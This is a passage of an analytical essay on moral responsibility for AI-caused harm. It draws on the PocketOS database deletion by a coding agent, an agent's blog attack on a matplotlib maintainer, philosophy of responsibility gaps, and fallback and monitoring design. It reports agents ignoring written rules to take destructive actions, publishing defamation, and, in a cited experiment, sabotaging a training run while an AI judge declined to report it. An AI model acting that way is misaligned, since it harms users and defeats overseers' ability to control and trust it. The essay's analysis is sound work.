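Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data, and no way to limit a token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but accepts that the page for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a program can act, whereas Crane also wanted to limit what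 it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for its live website, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

The evidence about the backups is better. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Well before the incident, a customer, tlonny, had raised almost exactly this risk on Railway's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Tlonny often wiped test volumes and was afraid of wiping the live one by mistake and losing its backups too. Someone suggested keeping a copy elsewhere. Railway did keep separate copies in case of disasters, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable, so they did not help the rental firms on Saturday.

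Each of the main choices could have gone differently:

| Choice | Who made it | What another choice would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Using Claude Opus 4.6 | PocketOS; Anthropic trained the model | A different model might have stopped and asked, but nobody could have counted on it |
| Relying on written rules against destructive commands | Cursor and PocketOS | A block outside the model's control, or a person's approval of the command, could have prevented the deletion |
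| Leaving a powerful token in a file the agent could read | PocketOS, after Railway's page made the broadest token the easiest to create | Keeping it out of the agent's reach would have closed this route |
| Deleting a volume as soon as a program asks | Railway | A delay of 48 hours would have let PocketOS cancel the deletion |
| Keeping no recent copy outside the volume that the customer could restore | Railway and PocketOS | The deletion would still have happened, but PocketOS would have lost only the data entered since the last copy |

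The delay is the clearest case of a precaution that would have taken little effort, because Railway already had it on its website, where customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. A reply on Railway's behalf in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that only the API skipped the delay and that Railway has since added it there. Abdelwahab explains that the API was meant for scripts, which delete a volume because a person has already decided that they should. That assumption was sensible until agents began to write their own commands. Railway knew by April 2026 that agents were doing this, since it was advertising a special connection for them. That connection offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, but the agent at PocketOS didn't use it.

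Cursor also had reason to doubt that written rules were enough. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to stop the agent from changing anything. An agent had deleted files after the user typed an instruction not to run anything.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, assigns his own company little of the blame. He calls the incident a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup arrangements, and says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. That is a fair excuse for underestimating the token, but a weaker one for keeping no recent copy of the data outside Railway, given what was in the documentation.

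The loss also depended on a combination of conditions that no single company had created. A token forgotten in an unrelated file is a modest risk when the only people using the computer are employees who know what the token is for, but it is much more dangerous when the computer also runs a program that searches files for a way around an obstacle.

### Why the shares need not add up

Several rows in the table describe a choice that could have prevented the whole loss on its own. If each party's responsibility were measured by how much of the loss it could have prevented, PocketOS would have 100 per cent for the token, Cursor could have 100 per cent for not blocking the command, and Railway would have nearly 100 per cent for deleting immediately. The total is about 300 per cent because responsibility in this sense isn't divided among the parties.

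The compensation owed is a fixed sum that can be divided. If the rental firms lost 50,000 dollars, they should receive 50,000 dollars once, so whatever Railway pays reduces what PocketOS owes. Courts therefore divide the money, sometimes by percentage of fault. This doesn't imply that a company becomes less blameworthy whenever someone else is also found to be at fault.

Another party's conduct can reduce your blame, but only by changing what you could have known or done. If Railway's website led PocketOS to believe that the token could only manage domains, PocketOS was less careless in leaving it in a file. Railway's carelessness about something else would not make PocketOS any less careless. Sometimes another party's faults increase your own. Once Cursor knew that its agents sometimes ignored written rules, it had more reason to put a barrier in front of dangerous commands.

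Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. He means responsibility as answerability, which is close to accountability. On his view, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault. A lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck meets both conditions, because he caused a collision and all drivers have a duty to guard against collisions. The child's parents can demand an answer from him, even if all he can tell them is that he did his best and failed.

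Kiener's argument starts from John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when you fail to act on it. If you promised to take your children to the beach and couldn't, you still have a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had a reason to keep the child safe. He can no longer do that, and Kiener thinks the next best thing includes answering to the parents, since treating the death as nothing to do with him would be a further wrong. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect of such a driver, not as a proof.

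With AI, many people usually meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but have less grip. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that in such cases people are responsible only for the part of the outcome they caused. Kiener replies that causing part of an outcome is different from partly causing it. If two assassins each fire a bullet, and it takes both bullets to kill the victim, neither is responsible for half a death. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer, or make it sensible to question somebody else first, but they are still answerable. Kiener agrees with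 Michael Zimmerman that someone can be fully responsible for something without being the only person responsible.

A defender of the responsibility gap could accept all of this. Kiener has shown, at most, that many people must answer for a harm. They could all have to answer for it without any of them deserving blame, which is what worried Matthias and Sparrow and what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a culpability gap.

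Kiener's requirement of causation also means, oddly, that only one of two equally careless people may be answerable for a harm. He holds that if Dan's settings cause a crash that a fault in Carol's safety system would otherwise have caused, only Dan is answerable for it. Suppose another PocketOS employee had been just as careless and left an equally powerful token in a second file, which the agent never opened because it found the first. On Kiener's view, that employee would not have to answer to the rental firms, which is probably right. But a company that wants to prevent the next deletion should talk to both employees.

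### When everybody is responsible

People often worry that when responsibility is shared, no one will take it. The customer who got 11 dollars for her pan writes to the shop, which refers her to the software firm. The firm says that the model behaved unexpectedly and suggests contacting the developer. All three owe her an answer, but each can expect another to give it. Kiener accepts that an abundance of responsibility is hard to manage in practice, and regards this as the real challenge that AI poses for responsibility.

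PocketOS handled its responsibility to its customers reasonably well. The rental firms had probably never heard of Railway, so they turned to PocketOS, and Crane helped them before anyone had settled who was at fault. He got less help from PocketOS's own supplier, Railway, which still couldn't tell him after 30 hours whether it could recover the data.

A sensible arrangement would be for the companies to agree before launch which of them answers to customers, usually the one customers know. The others would promise to give that company information within a fixed time. This would settle whom customers contact without changing what each company is responsible for. The company they contact needs the means to get answers from the others, or it won't be able to help.

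Psychological evidence suggests that the worry is justified, although people don't treat blame as a fixed sum. In the five experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, British and American participants read about a user, an AI system and some hacked bank accounts. They rated how much each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could give every party 100.

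When the user told the AI to make money by hacking the accounts, participants gave the user an average blame score of 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose hacking, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The scores hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. Participants blamed people more than machines for doing the same thing. When the AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the accounts, the human scored about 94, compared with 74 for the AI when the roles were reversed.

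Another experiment added the system's developer, who had either skipped the security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer's causal role about the same in both versions. They gave the user lower ratings when the story included the developer, even though the user had also left the AI unsupervised.

The most revealing change was smaller still. The researchers told one group that the AI consisted of two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the method, average blame came out as follows:

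| | AI described as one system | AI described as two parts |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50 | 28 |
| AI system | 74 | – |
| Language model | – | 70 |
| Tool | – | 79 |
| Total | about 123 | about 177 |

The total rating rose by more than 50 points, which suggests that blame is not a fixed sum, although adding up ratings like this is crude. Even so, the user's score fell by more than 20 points just because the description named more parts. Online participants were judging imaginary cases, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a jury or an angry customer. If it does apply to them, a company could make itself look better by publishing a detailed diagram of its suppliers.

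The design of a system can affect the conduct of its users. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The studies often used a task in which people report die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. When participants made the reports themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Other participants had to let a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it. Some wrote explicit rules for what to report for each roll, some chose examples for the machine to learn from, and some set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. Only 12 to 16 per cent of those who used the goal scale were honest.

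Somebody who wants to cheat by explicit rule has to write down that a roll of one should count as a six, while moving a slider towards profit gets a similar result without saying so. The slider's designer has made cheating more comfortable and should answer for that, particularly after learning how people use it. The participants are no less to blame, since they could have moved the slider the other way. The study also found that language models were far more likely than human assistants to obey a fully dishonest instruction. A shop that replaces its clerks with an agent therefore loses people who might have refused to cheat for it. Explicit prohibitions made the models less obedient, but usually didn't stop them completely.

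### An agent without a known owner

In the cases so far, there were too many people to ask, but in February 2026 the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, had nobody to ask. An account called crabby-rathbun had offered them a small improvement to their code. A few days later, Willison (2026) noted signs that an AI agent was running the account through OpenClaw, a program for operating such agents.

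Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, turned the offer down. He explains that matplotlib requires a human to take part in every contribution, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it. The agent responded with a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

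The open-source developer couldn't find out who was behind the agent. In the middle of the month, its operator came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" and claimed not to have asked for the blog post or read it before it appeared. The day-to-day instructions were messages such as "Respond how you want." A file describing the agent's personality called it a programming god and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down.

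If this is true, no person decided to attack Shambaugh. But although the agent appeared to have no owner, it had an operator all along, who wrote or accepted the personality file, let the agent publish without review, and kept it running for six days after the attack. Keeping it running is the hardest to excuse, because the operator no longer had to foresee anything and only had to switch the agent off.

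The operator also chose to remain anonymous, which let them explain the experiment without facing the consequences. The Decoder reports that the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Knowledge in an ordinary supply chain is split because firms have different jobs or keep secrets from one another, but here one person split it on purpose. This makes the operator more blameworthy, because it left both the victim and the model companies less able to stop the harm.

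Open-source projects are vulnerable to AI agents that act alone because they accept work from strangers. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the AI policies of six projects and foundations. Four of the policies make "the contributor" responsible but don't address cases where there is no human contributor. Only those of matplotlib and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, deal explicitly with agents that act alone. LLVM requires a human author who has read the code and can answer questions about it during review. Matplotlib bans contributions from autonomous agents, and can block the account and report it to GitHub.

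The same agent had sent code to SymPy, a mathematics library whose policy assumed that a person was operating the AI. Someone pointed out on the project's mailing list that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed an amendment to cover this case, but SymPy hadn't adopted it by 7 May 2026, according to Manita and Amari.

These rules rely on the project's only power, which is to refuse work. A project that accepts code only from people who can answer for it doesn't need to find out who owns an agent. That protects the code, but it didn't protect Shambaugh. After matplotlib had correctly applied its rule, the agent attacked him in a blog post, which it could publish without a maintainer's approval.

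Companies that provide accounts are better placed to help. GitHub could require anyone who runs an agent to leave contact details, which it would keep private unless the agent harmed somebody. Some honest programmers have good reasons to stay anonymous, so the rule would have to apply only to agents. Determined operators would lie, but the rule would probably have worked on an operator who said they meant well and weren't paying attention.

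## Harm for which nobody is to blame

AI systems can cause harm even when their makers have done everything that anyone could fairly ask of them. Porter's care-home robot, for example, wrenched a resident's shoulders while a lawnmower was running outside. Suppose its makers had tested it for years with many kinds of people, told the home what it still got wrong, and sold it for the good purpose of preventing falls and protecting carers' backs. If there was no carelessness, nobody is to blame for the injury. But it would be strange if the makers responded to it as they would to news of an accident in another country.

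### The lorry driver

Kiener's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck, comes from Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck", which Information Philosopher reproduces. The driver is not at fault, but he feels differently about the death than any spectator would, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. Anyone can wish the accident hadn't happened, but only the driver can wish that *he* hadn't done it. He may also want to make amends.

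The driver's friends will tell him that it wasn't his fault. Williams thinks they are right to comfort him, but adds that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. Such a driver might climb down, remark that he had been within the speed limit, and ask how soon he could go on. Everything he said might be true, and he would still seem not to have understood that he had killed a child.

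The feeling is puzzling because the driver seems to reproach himself for something that was not his fault (Sussman 2014, *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that drivers can almost never be sure they did everything they could. The driver might have driven a little more slowly or had his brakes checked more recently. On this view, he regrets a fault he may have committed.

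Wojtowicz disagrees in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*. He thinks the driver can quickly satisfy himself that he drove safely and still have the feeling. One of his examples is a member of a firing squad who believes the convict deserves to die and doesn't regret the execution, but does regret having killed him. Real firing squads often load one rifle with a blank, so that each member can tell himself that his own shot wasn't fatal. The blank would have little point if only the execution itself might trouble them.

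Both explanations fit engineers. The engineer who tuned the robot's grip will wonder whether another month of testing would have included a lawnmower, and there is always another test she could have run on the software. Her doubt is useful if it makes her look for something she missed. If she finds nothing, she may still regret that *her* robot hurt a man. Williams says that people can feel agent-regret about almost anything they cause through an intentional act, and the engineer built the robot intentionally.

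But the engineer's feelings do little for the resident. Some engineers will feel nothing, and others will torment themselves, which Williams admits can be irrational. So an account of what the makers owe the resident has to be about their duties.

### Taking responsibility without blame

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gives such an account. Goetze is willing to accept that nobody is to blame for harm done by autonomous systems, but argues that the computing professionals who designed them must take responsibility anyway. The argument builds on moral entanglement, the tie that Goetze also sees between parents and children, and runs roughly as follows:

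1. People are morally entangled with something if it is unclear where their own agency ends and its behaviour begins.
2. People who are morally entangled with something that causes harm have reason to take responsibility for the harm, by doing some of what a person at fault would have to do.
3. Computing professionals are morally entangled with the autonomous systems they design.
4. Therefore, they have reason to take responsibility for harm these systems cause, even if they are not to blame. If the entanglement is strong, they are obliged to.

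The first premise is a definition. Goetze supports the second by appealing to what we expect of parents. If a child angrily poured hot gravy into a cousin's lap and the parents only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think the parents had failed to grasp something about being parents. Goetze adds that people who have suffered harm need someone to take responsibility for it, and often there is no wrongdoer to do so.

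The third premise has to apply to machines that learn, since Matthias argued that their designers lose control of them. Goetze replies that the designers choose the training data, write the reward function and judge when training has succeeded. Their intentions are therefore still part of the system, mixed with whatever it has learned. The designers are also usually in the best position to anticipate harm and correct the system afterwards.

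Entanglement comes in degrees, and weak entanglement gives people only a reason to take responsibility, which other reasons can outweigh. Goetze measures its strength by how important the relationship is to a person's identity, so parents owe more for what their children do than citizens do for what their state does.

The same ties let people take some credit. The owner of a dog that rescues a stranger can accept a little praise, and the robot's designers can be proud of the falls it prevents. But a company that advertises preventing those falls as its own achievement can't then describe the wrenched shoulders as the robot's doing.

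Goetze's conclusion seems sounder than the argument for it. If the duty came from an unclear boundary, a good investigation could remove it. But if the robot's logs showed exactly how each engineer's work contributed to the pull, the makers would owe the resident no less of an explanation, and could give him a better one. Identity is also a strange measure of the duty, because it implies that an engineer who lives for her work owes him more than a colleague who does it for the money. Porter and Kiener reach similar conclusions without relying on an unclear boundary or on how anyone feels about their job. Porter argues from the makers' having delegated the lifting to a robot, and Kiener from the duty they already had to guard against injuries.

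### Payments, gestures and junior engineers

One objection is that this is only a duty to pay compensation. Williams tests this by supposing that an insurer compensates the victim and somebody else has already paid the premiums. If knowing this would settle any unease the agent feels, the agent was concerned only about who should bear the cost. For the refunds, the objection is nearly right, since few of the 400 customers would want much more than their money and a short explanation. But an insurer can't tell the resident why the robot hurt him, or make the robot safe to use tomorrow. Nor can an insurer make up for the death of a child. Goetze adds that a law requiring firms to pay even when they are not at fault doesn't settle how people should treat one another afterwards.

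Another objection is that a chief executive can announce that the company "takes full responsibility" and then change nothing. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne (2025) reports that he and Tonkens believe a person can voluntarily accept blame in advance for what a robot does, and that Kiener believes a person can also do so afterwards.

Accepting blame doesn't make anyone blameworthy, any more than being blamed by others does. People can, however, choose to take on duties, as they do when they make a promise. The robot's makers can therefore make a useful announcement by stating who will explain the accident and by when, who will pay for the resident's treatment, and what will happen to the other robots in the meantime. On Goetze's account, the resident is entitled to demand these things of strongly entangled makers, and refusing may be a further wrong.

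The argument may also ask too much of junior engineers. Suppose a 24-year-old wrote the code that controls the robot's wrists, following someone else's specification, and has since moved to another firm. She can't recall the robots, pay for physiotherapy or speak for the company. Goetze can reply that her tie to the robot is weak, and that the people who authorised and deployed the system are entangled with it too. But this reply may fail if identity determines the strength of the tie, because she may identify with her first product more than a director does with his fortieth.

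A better view is that people owe what their position allows them to do. The directors can apologise publicly, pay compensation, and withdraw the product. The engineer can tell investigators honestly what she did and why, though her profession is unlikely to make her do so. Goetze notes that computing associations rarely censure a member, and that a member they expel can go on working in the field, unlike a doctor found guilty of malpractice.

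### The wish to punish

The injured resident's family may want somebody to suffer for what happened. Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* that this wish will often go unmet when a robot causes the harm. Retribution is punishment given because someone deserves it, not because it will deter others. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment. Robots will cause more harm as they do more, but they can't deserve punishment and their makers often don't. Danaher calls this mismatch between what people want and what anyone deserves the retribution gap. He isn't objecting to robots or claiming that the gap urgently needs filling.

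His evidence that people want to punish includes experiments in which they punished those who broke a group's norms, even at a cost to themselves. In other studies, people punished according to how blameworthy the offender was, sometimes after saying they favoured deterrence. He also points out that fining banks after the 2008 financial crisis did not satisfy the public, and many people wanted individual bankers punished.

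Danaher's gap also includes some harm for which somebody is to blame. He thinks only people who intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent, deserve retribution. If the firm that built the refund agent was merely careless in not testing new product codes, it is to blame for the wrong refunds, but by his standard nobody there deserves retribution.

When people can't find a suitable target for blame, they may choose an unsuitable one, such as the machine. In one study that Danaher cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. In another, people held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked. A company could exploit this by building a robot that has a friendly face and doesn't explain its actions, so that the public gets angry with the robot instead of the company.

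People may also blame whoever was in charge. One proposal would treat the managers of robot companies like military commanders, who are held responsible for what their troops do. Danaher warns against this, citing Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for war crimes his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. In the care home, the most likely scapegoat is the care worker who happened to be in the room. Danaher also fears that people will lose trust in courts that never find anyone to punish, and may seek revenge themselves.

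Scapegoating is a real danger, but Danaher's own evidence suggests a way to reduce it. If people punish according to blameworthiness, their wish to punish should weaken when they learn that nobody was at fault. Few people want to imprison a lorry driver who did nothing wrong. The wish to punish is probably strongest when the company refuses to say what happened and the family suspects a cover-up. If so, a prompt and honest explanation would protect the care worker better than a search for somebody else to punish.

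### When gaps occur, and what would be bad about them

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to say when they occur and why they are bad. By his definition, a gap exists only if a system's autonomy is the reason nobody can justly be blamed for what it does. He thinks careless and malicious people are still to blame even if they could not predict or control what the system did, so gaps can occur only when people have taken due care. Königs asks what conduct would be blameless if it led an autonomous system to cause harm, but blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause the same harm.

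The example of the care-home robot doesn't meet this challenge. Suppose the home had instead used an ordinary electric hoist, made with just as much care, and electrical interference from the lawnmower had made it jerk in a way no competent engineer would have expected. Nobody would be to blame for that either. In both cases, the makers are excused because they took care, not because the machine was autonomous. By Königs's definition, the resident has had an accident and there is no responsibility gap.

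Defenders of the responsibility gap would do better to compare the robot with a human carer, whom we might well blame for wrenching a resident's shoulders. Himmelreich defines such gaps by a comparison of this kind. Königs objects that the result depends on which human we imagine, and a carer who misread a gesture because of the noise might be blameless too. That is true, but a carer who kept pulling after the resident cried out would be to blame. If a robot did the same despite its makers' best efforts, nobody would be to blame. This gives defenders a reasonable account of when gaps occur, although Königs would probably say it changes his question.

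Champagne thinks responsibility gaps are problems by definition, just as calamities are, so nobody needs to explain why they are bad. He argues that if being able to assign responsibility is good, being unable to assign it is bad. But this doesn't follow when nobody has done wrong. Failing to find a murderer is bad because someone is to blame for the death. When lightning burns down a barn, the fire is a misfortune, but it isn't also bad that nobody is to blame.

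A more practical worry is that makers who can't be blamed will stop being careful. Königs replies that careless makers still face blame, a moral duty to pay for damage, and punishment, because gaps in responsibility occur only where people have taken care. Champagne objects that a truly autonomous robot breaks the causal link between its makers and its actions, so even careless makers could excuse themselves. He compares such robots to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that choose their own direction, and asks whether we would give the police guns like that. Presumably we wouldn't, and we would blame whoever had issued the guns if a bullet hit a passer-by, so the comparison supports Königs.

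Königs is right about what careless makers deserve, but a company's behaviour also depends on how much it expects to lose. Suppose the robot's makers can save 100,000 dollars by skipping some tests, but someone will then get hurt, and the makers will lose 500,000 dollars if investigators can prove that they were careless. If the chance of proof is nine in ten, the expected cost of skipping the tests is 450,000 dollars, so testing is cheaper. If the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is only 50,000 dollars, and a company that cares only about money will skip the tests.

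Königs admits that it is hard to say what due care requires with new technology, so people will sometimes be blamed more or less than they deserve. He thinks this makes it hard to find out who is responsible, but doesn't mean that nobody is. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't restore the incentive to take care. A careless company will offer the same excuse as a careful one, and its incentive depends on whether others can tell them apart. Good records of tests and decisions would help. So might a duty to pay for damage regardless of blame, which Königs suggests need not be unjust.

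Sparrow has a different reason for thinking gaps are bad. In a passage that Königs quotes, he says that an army owes its enemies at least the respect of having someone accept responsibility for their deaths. Königs replies that saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect, and that an army could show respect in other ways, such as building a monument or holding a minute's silence. He is right that saving a life matters more, but a widow can't learn from a monument why a drone killed her husband. She needs someone to find out and tell her, and the army can give her that even if nobody is to blame.

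### What the makers still owe

The makers of the care-home robot are not to blame for the injury, but they are responsible for it in other senses. They and the home helped to cause it. They are accountable to the resident, who can ask what happened, what they had tested, and why they thought the risk was worth taking. Depending on the law, they may also be liable for his treatment. Both also still have duties that come with their roles. The home has to decide whether to use the robot that evening, and the makers have to warn other homes. If they don't, they will be to blame for that, though still not for the first injury.

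It is less clear whether they should apologise, since an apology often admits fault. But they can tell the resident that they are sorry their robot hurt him. Williams's driver might say something similar to the child's parents, and mean it, without admitting fault.

The makers also have to try to prevent the next injury, which may be difficult. They could program the robot to let go whenever it can't interpret what a resident is doing, but a man halfway out of his chair would then fall.

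## Fallback mechanisms and how they change the outcome

When the care-home robot can't interpret a resident's movements, it could lock its arms, hold his weight and sound a buzzer instead of pulling or letting go. This requires a carer close enough to hear the buzzer.

A fallback mechanism is what a system's builders have designed it to do when its normal operation fails. It can make failures less harmful, but it doesn't make them rarer. With a fallback, the lawnmower would still disrupt the robot's operation as often as before, but the resident would be frightened instead of injured.

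### What a system can fall back on

The simplest fallback is a safe stop. If a lift starts to fall, brakes clamp onto its rails and hold it there.

A system can also hand over control to a person, as an aircraft's autopilot does when it disconnects and sounds an alarm. Some self-driving cars rely on this. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* calls the person in the driver's seat a "fallback-ready user", who must respond to an obvious failure of the car as well as to a request to take over. However, handover takes time. In a report filed with a California regulator, the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) cites research in which drivers needed two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 176 to 264 feet in that time.

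A simpler backup controller can take over instead of a person. A smart thermostat that loses its internet connection can go back to a fixed timetable, which wastes some gas but keeps the pipes from freezing. A redundant component does the same job as the one that failed, like the second engine of an airliner.

In reduced operation, the system keeps working under narrower conditions. A California regulator barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways on 11 November 2026 because they kept entering construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban didn't cover ordinary streets. Waymo itself also restricted freeway driving in other markets while it reviewed the cars' performance.

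Finally, people can undo what the system did, as PocketOS tried to do with its three-month-old backup. Some harm, such as an injured shoulder, can't be undone this way, and some may be only partly reversible. The kitchenware shop can pay the 400 customers it underpaid, but it will have trouble getting money back from the other 3,000.

Most complex systems combine several of these. Cruise's cars had five "degraded states", depending on how much of their equipment still worked:

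| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over and parks at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses the secondary system to slow down gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
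| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Under the California Code of Regulations, a remote operator may also be able to bring the vehicle to that state. The more capability a car has lost, the worse the place where it stops, because it can no longer get to a better one. Some risk remains after it stops, since another driver may still run into a car standing in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on, even if that was the safest option available.

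### The steps every fallback needs

Suppose the software firm gives its refund agent a fallback for unknown product codes. The software has to detect that a code isn't on the price list, treat that as a reason to hold the payment, and then hold it. The refund then has to reach a safe state, such as a queue where it waits until morning. Somebody also has to find out about the queue, or it will grow until customers complain.

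Detection is often the hardest step. The agent matched the pan to a teaspoon and carried on, so a fallback that depended on the agent reporting its own doubts might never have started. Checking each code against the price list would have caught every unknown code. The system may also choose the wrong response after detecting a problem correctly. The action itself can fail too, for example if the program that has to carry out the stop command is the one that has frozen.

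A state that looks safe may not last. A car waiting in traffic, for example, is still using the power it needs to leave. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

A fallback with five steps also has five ways to fail. If each step works 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all five work about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵), so the fallback fails about one time in twenty.

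### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a system is safe when people are no worse off if it does nothing. A circular saw can be stopped safely, and so can the refund agent for a night. A ventilator or an aircraft in flight can't, because people need it to keep working. Whether the care-home robot can be switched off safely depends on what it is doing, since it can be switched off while standing in a corner but not while holding a man's weight.

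Where a system stops can matter as much as what kind of system it is. Railways generally want the driver of a burning train to leave a tunnel before stopping, since passengers can't easily escape the smoke inside. A self-driving car can safely stop in a parking bay but not on a level crossing. How long the system stops matters too. Few customers will suffer if a shop holds a refund overnight, but someone who waits a month for it may have to borrow money for rent.

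Engineers usually design a fallback for one machine, so it is easy to overlook how many machines might stop at once. One stopped robotaxi holds up the drivers behind it, but hundreds could obstruct a city's response to an earthquake or a fire. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised this danger after a power cut in San Francisco.

Builders therefore have to do more than make a system stop whenever the right action is unclear. They have to consider who will be depending on it when it stops, and how long those people can manage without it.

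### The arithmetic of layers

Builders often put one safeguard behind another. Suppose an agent makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 tasks, and a monitor that checks its work misses 10 per cent of those errors. A fallback, perhaps a rule that holds any unusual batch of refunds until morning, fails in 5 per cent of the cases that the monitor misses. The rate of harmful errors is then:

1/1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 per million tasks

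A million tasks produce 1,000 dangerous errors. The monitor misses 100 of them, and the fallback fails to contain five of those 100. Neither safeguard is especially good, but together they reduce the harm by a factor of 200.

The calculation assumes that the fallback copes as well with the errors the monitor misses as with any others. But an error usually gets past a monitor for a reason, and the same reason may defeat the fallback. Suppose half of the monitor's misses also defeat the fallback, instead of one in twenty:

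| Per million tasks | Separate weaknesses | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors the monitor misses | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the fallback also fails to contain | 5 | 50 |

The harm is ten times as great, although the agent and the monitor are the same as before. The firm might not discover this by testing the fallback on its own. If the fallback fails on 5 per cent of the errors that the monitor catches and 50 per cent of those it misses, it will fail on 9.5 per cent of a random sample of errors, which looks respectable. To find the problem, the firm has to test the fallback on the errors that got past the monitor. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* gives a related warning that the add-on skills used to assemble an agent can pass safety reviews individually and still break the rules when combined.

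### Common causes

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one event or mistake disables several safeguards that seemed independent. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the emergency generators. The refund agent could have a similar problem if a monitor checks its payments against the same wrong match between old and new codes that the agent used, because the monitor would then approve them all.

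AI systems can share weaknesses that a system diagram doesn't show. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Using models from different companies may help, but DeBardeleben warns that models trained on similar data by similar methods will still share many faults. A reviewer needs a different task or its own information, and sometimes a separate implementation. For the refund agent, ten lines of ordinary code that look up each product number might be a better check than a second language model.

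### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, was conventional automation, not AI. It pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to use only one on any flight, with no way to check it against the other.

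On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots repeatedly raised it again but eventually lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

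Boeing relied on the pilots as the fallback. It assumed they would recognise the movement as a familiar fault in the motor that adjusts the tail and counter it within seconds. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew did counter the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely. But Boeing had evidence that pilots might not react quickly enough. A 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives describes a 2012 simulator session in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond.

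The false sensor reading that set off MCAS also made it harder for the pilots to intervene, because it made the control column shake and triggered warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what MCAS was doing while dealing with these alarms, and their manuals hardly mentioned it. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would react to MCAS and the alarms together. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand.

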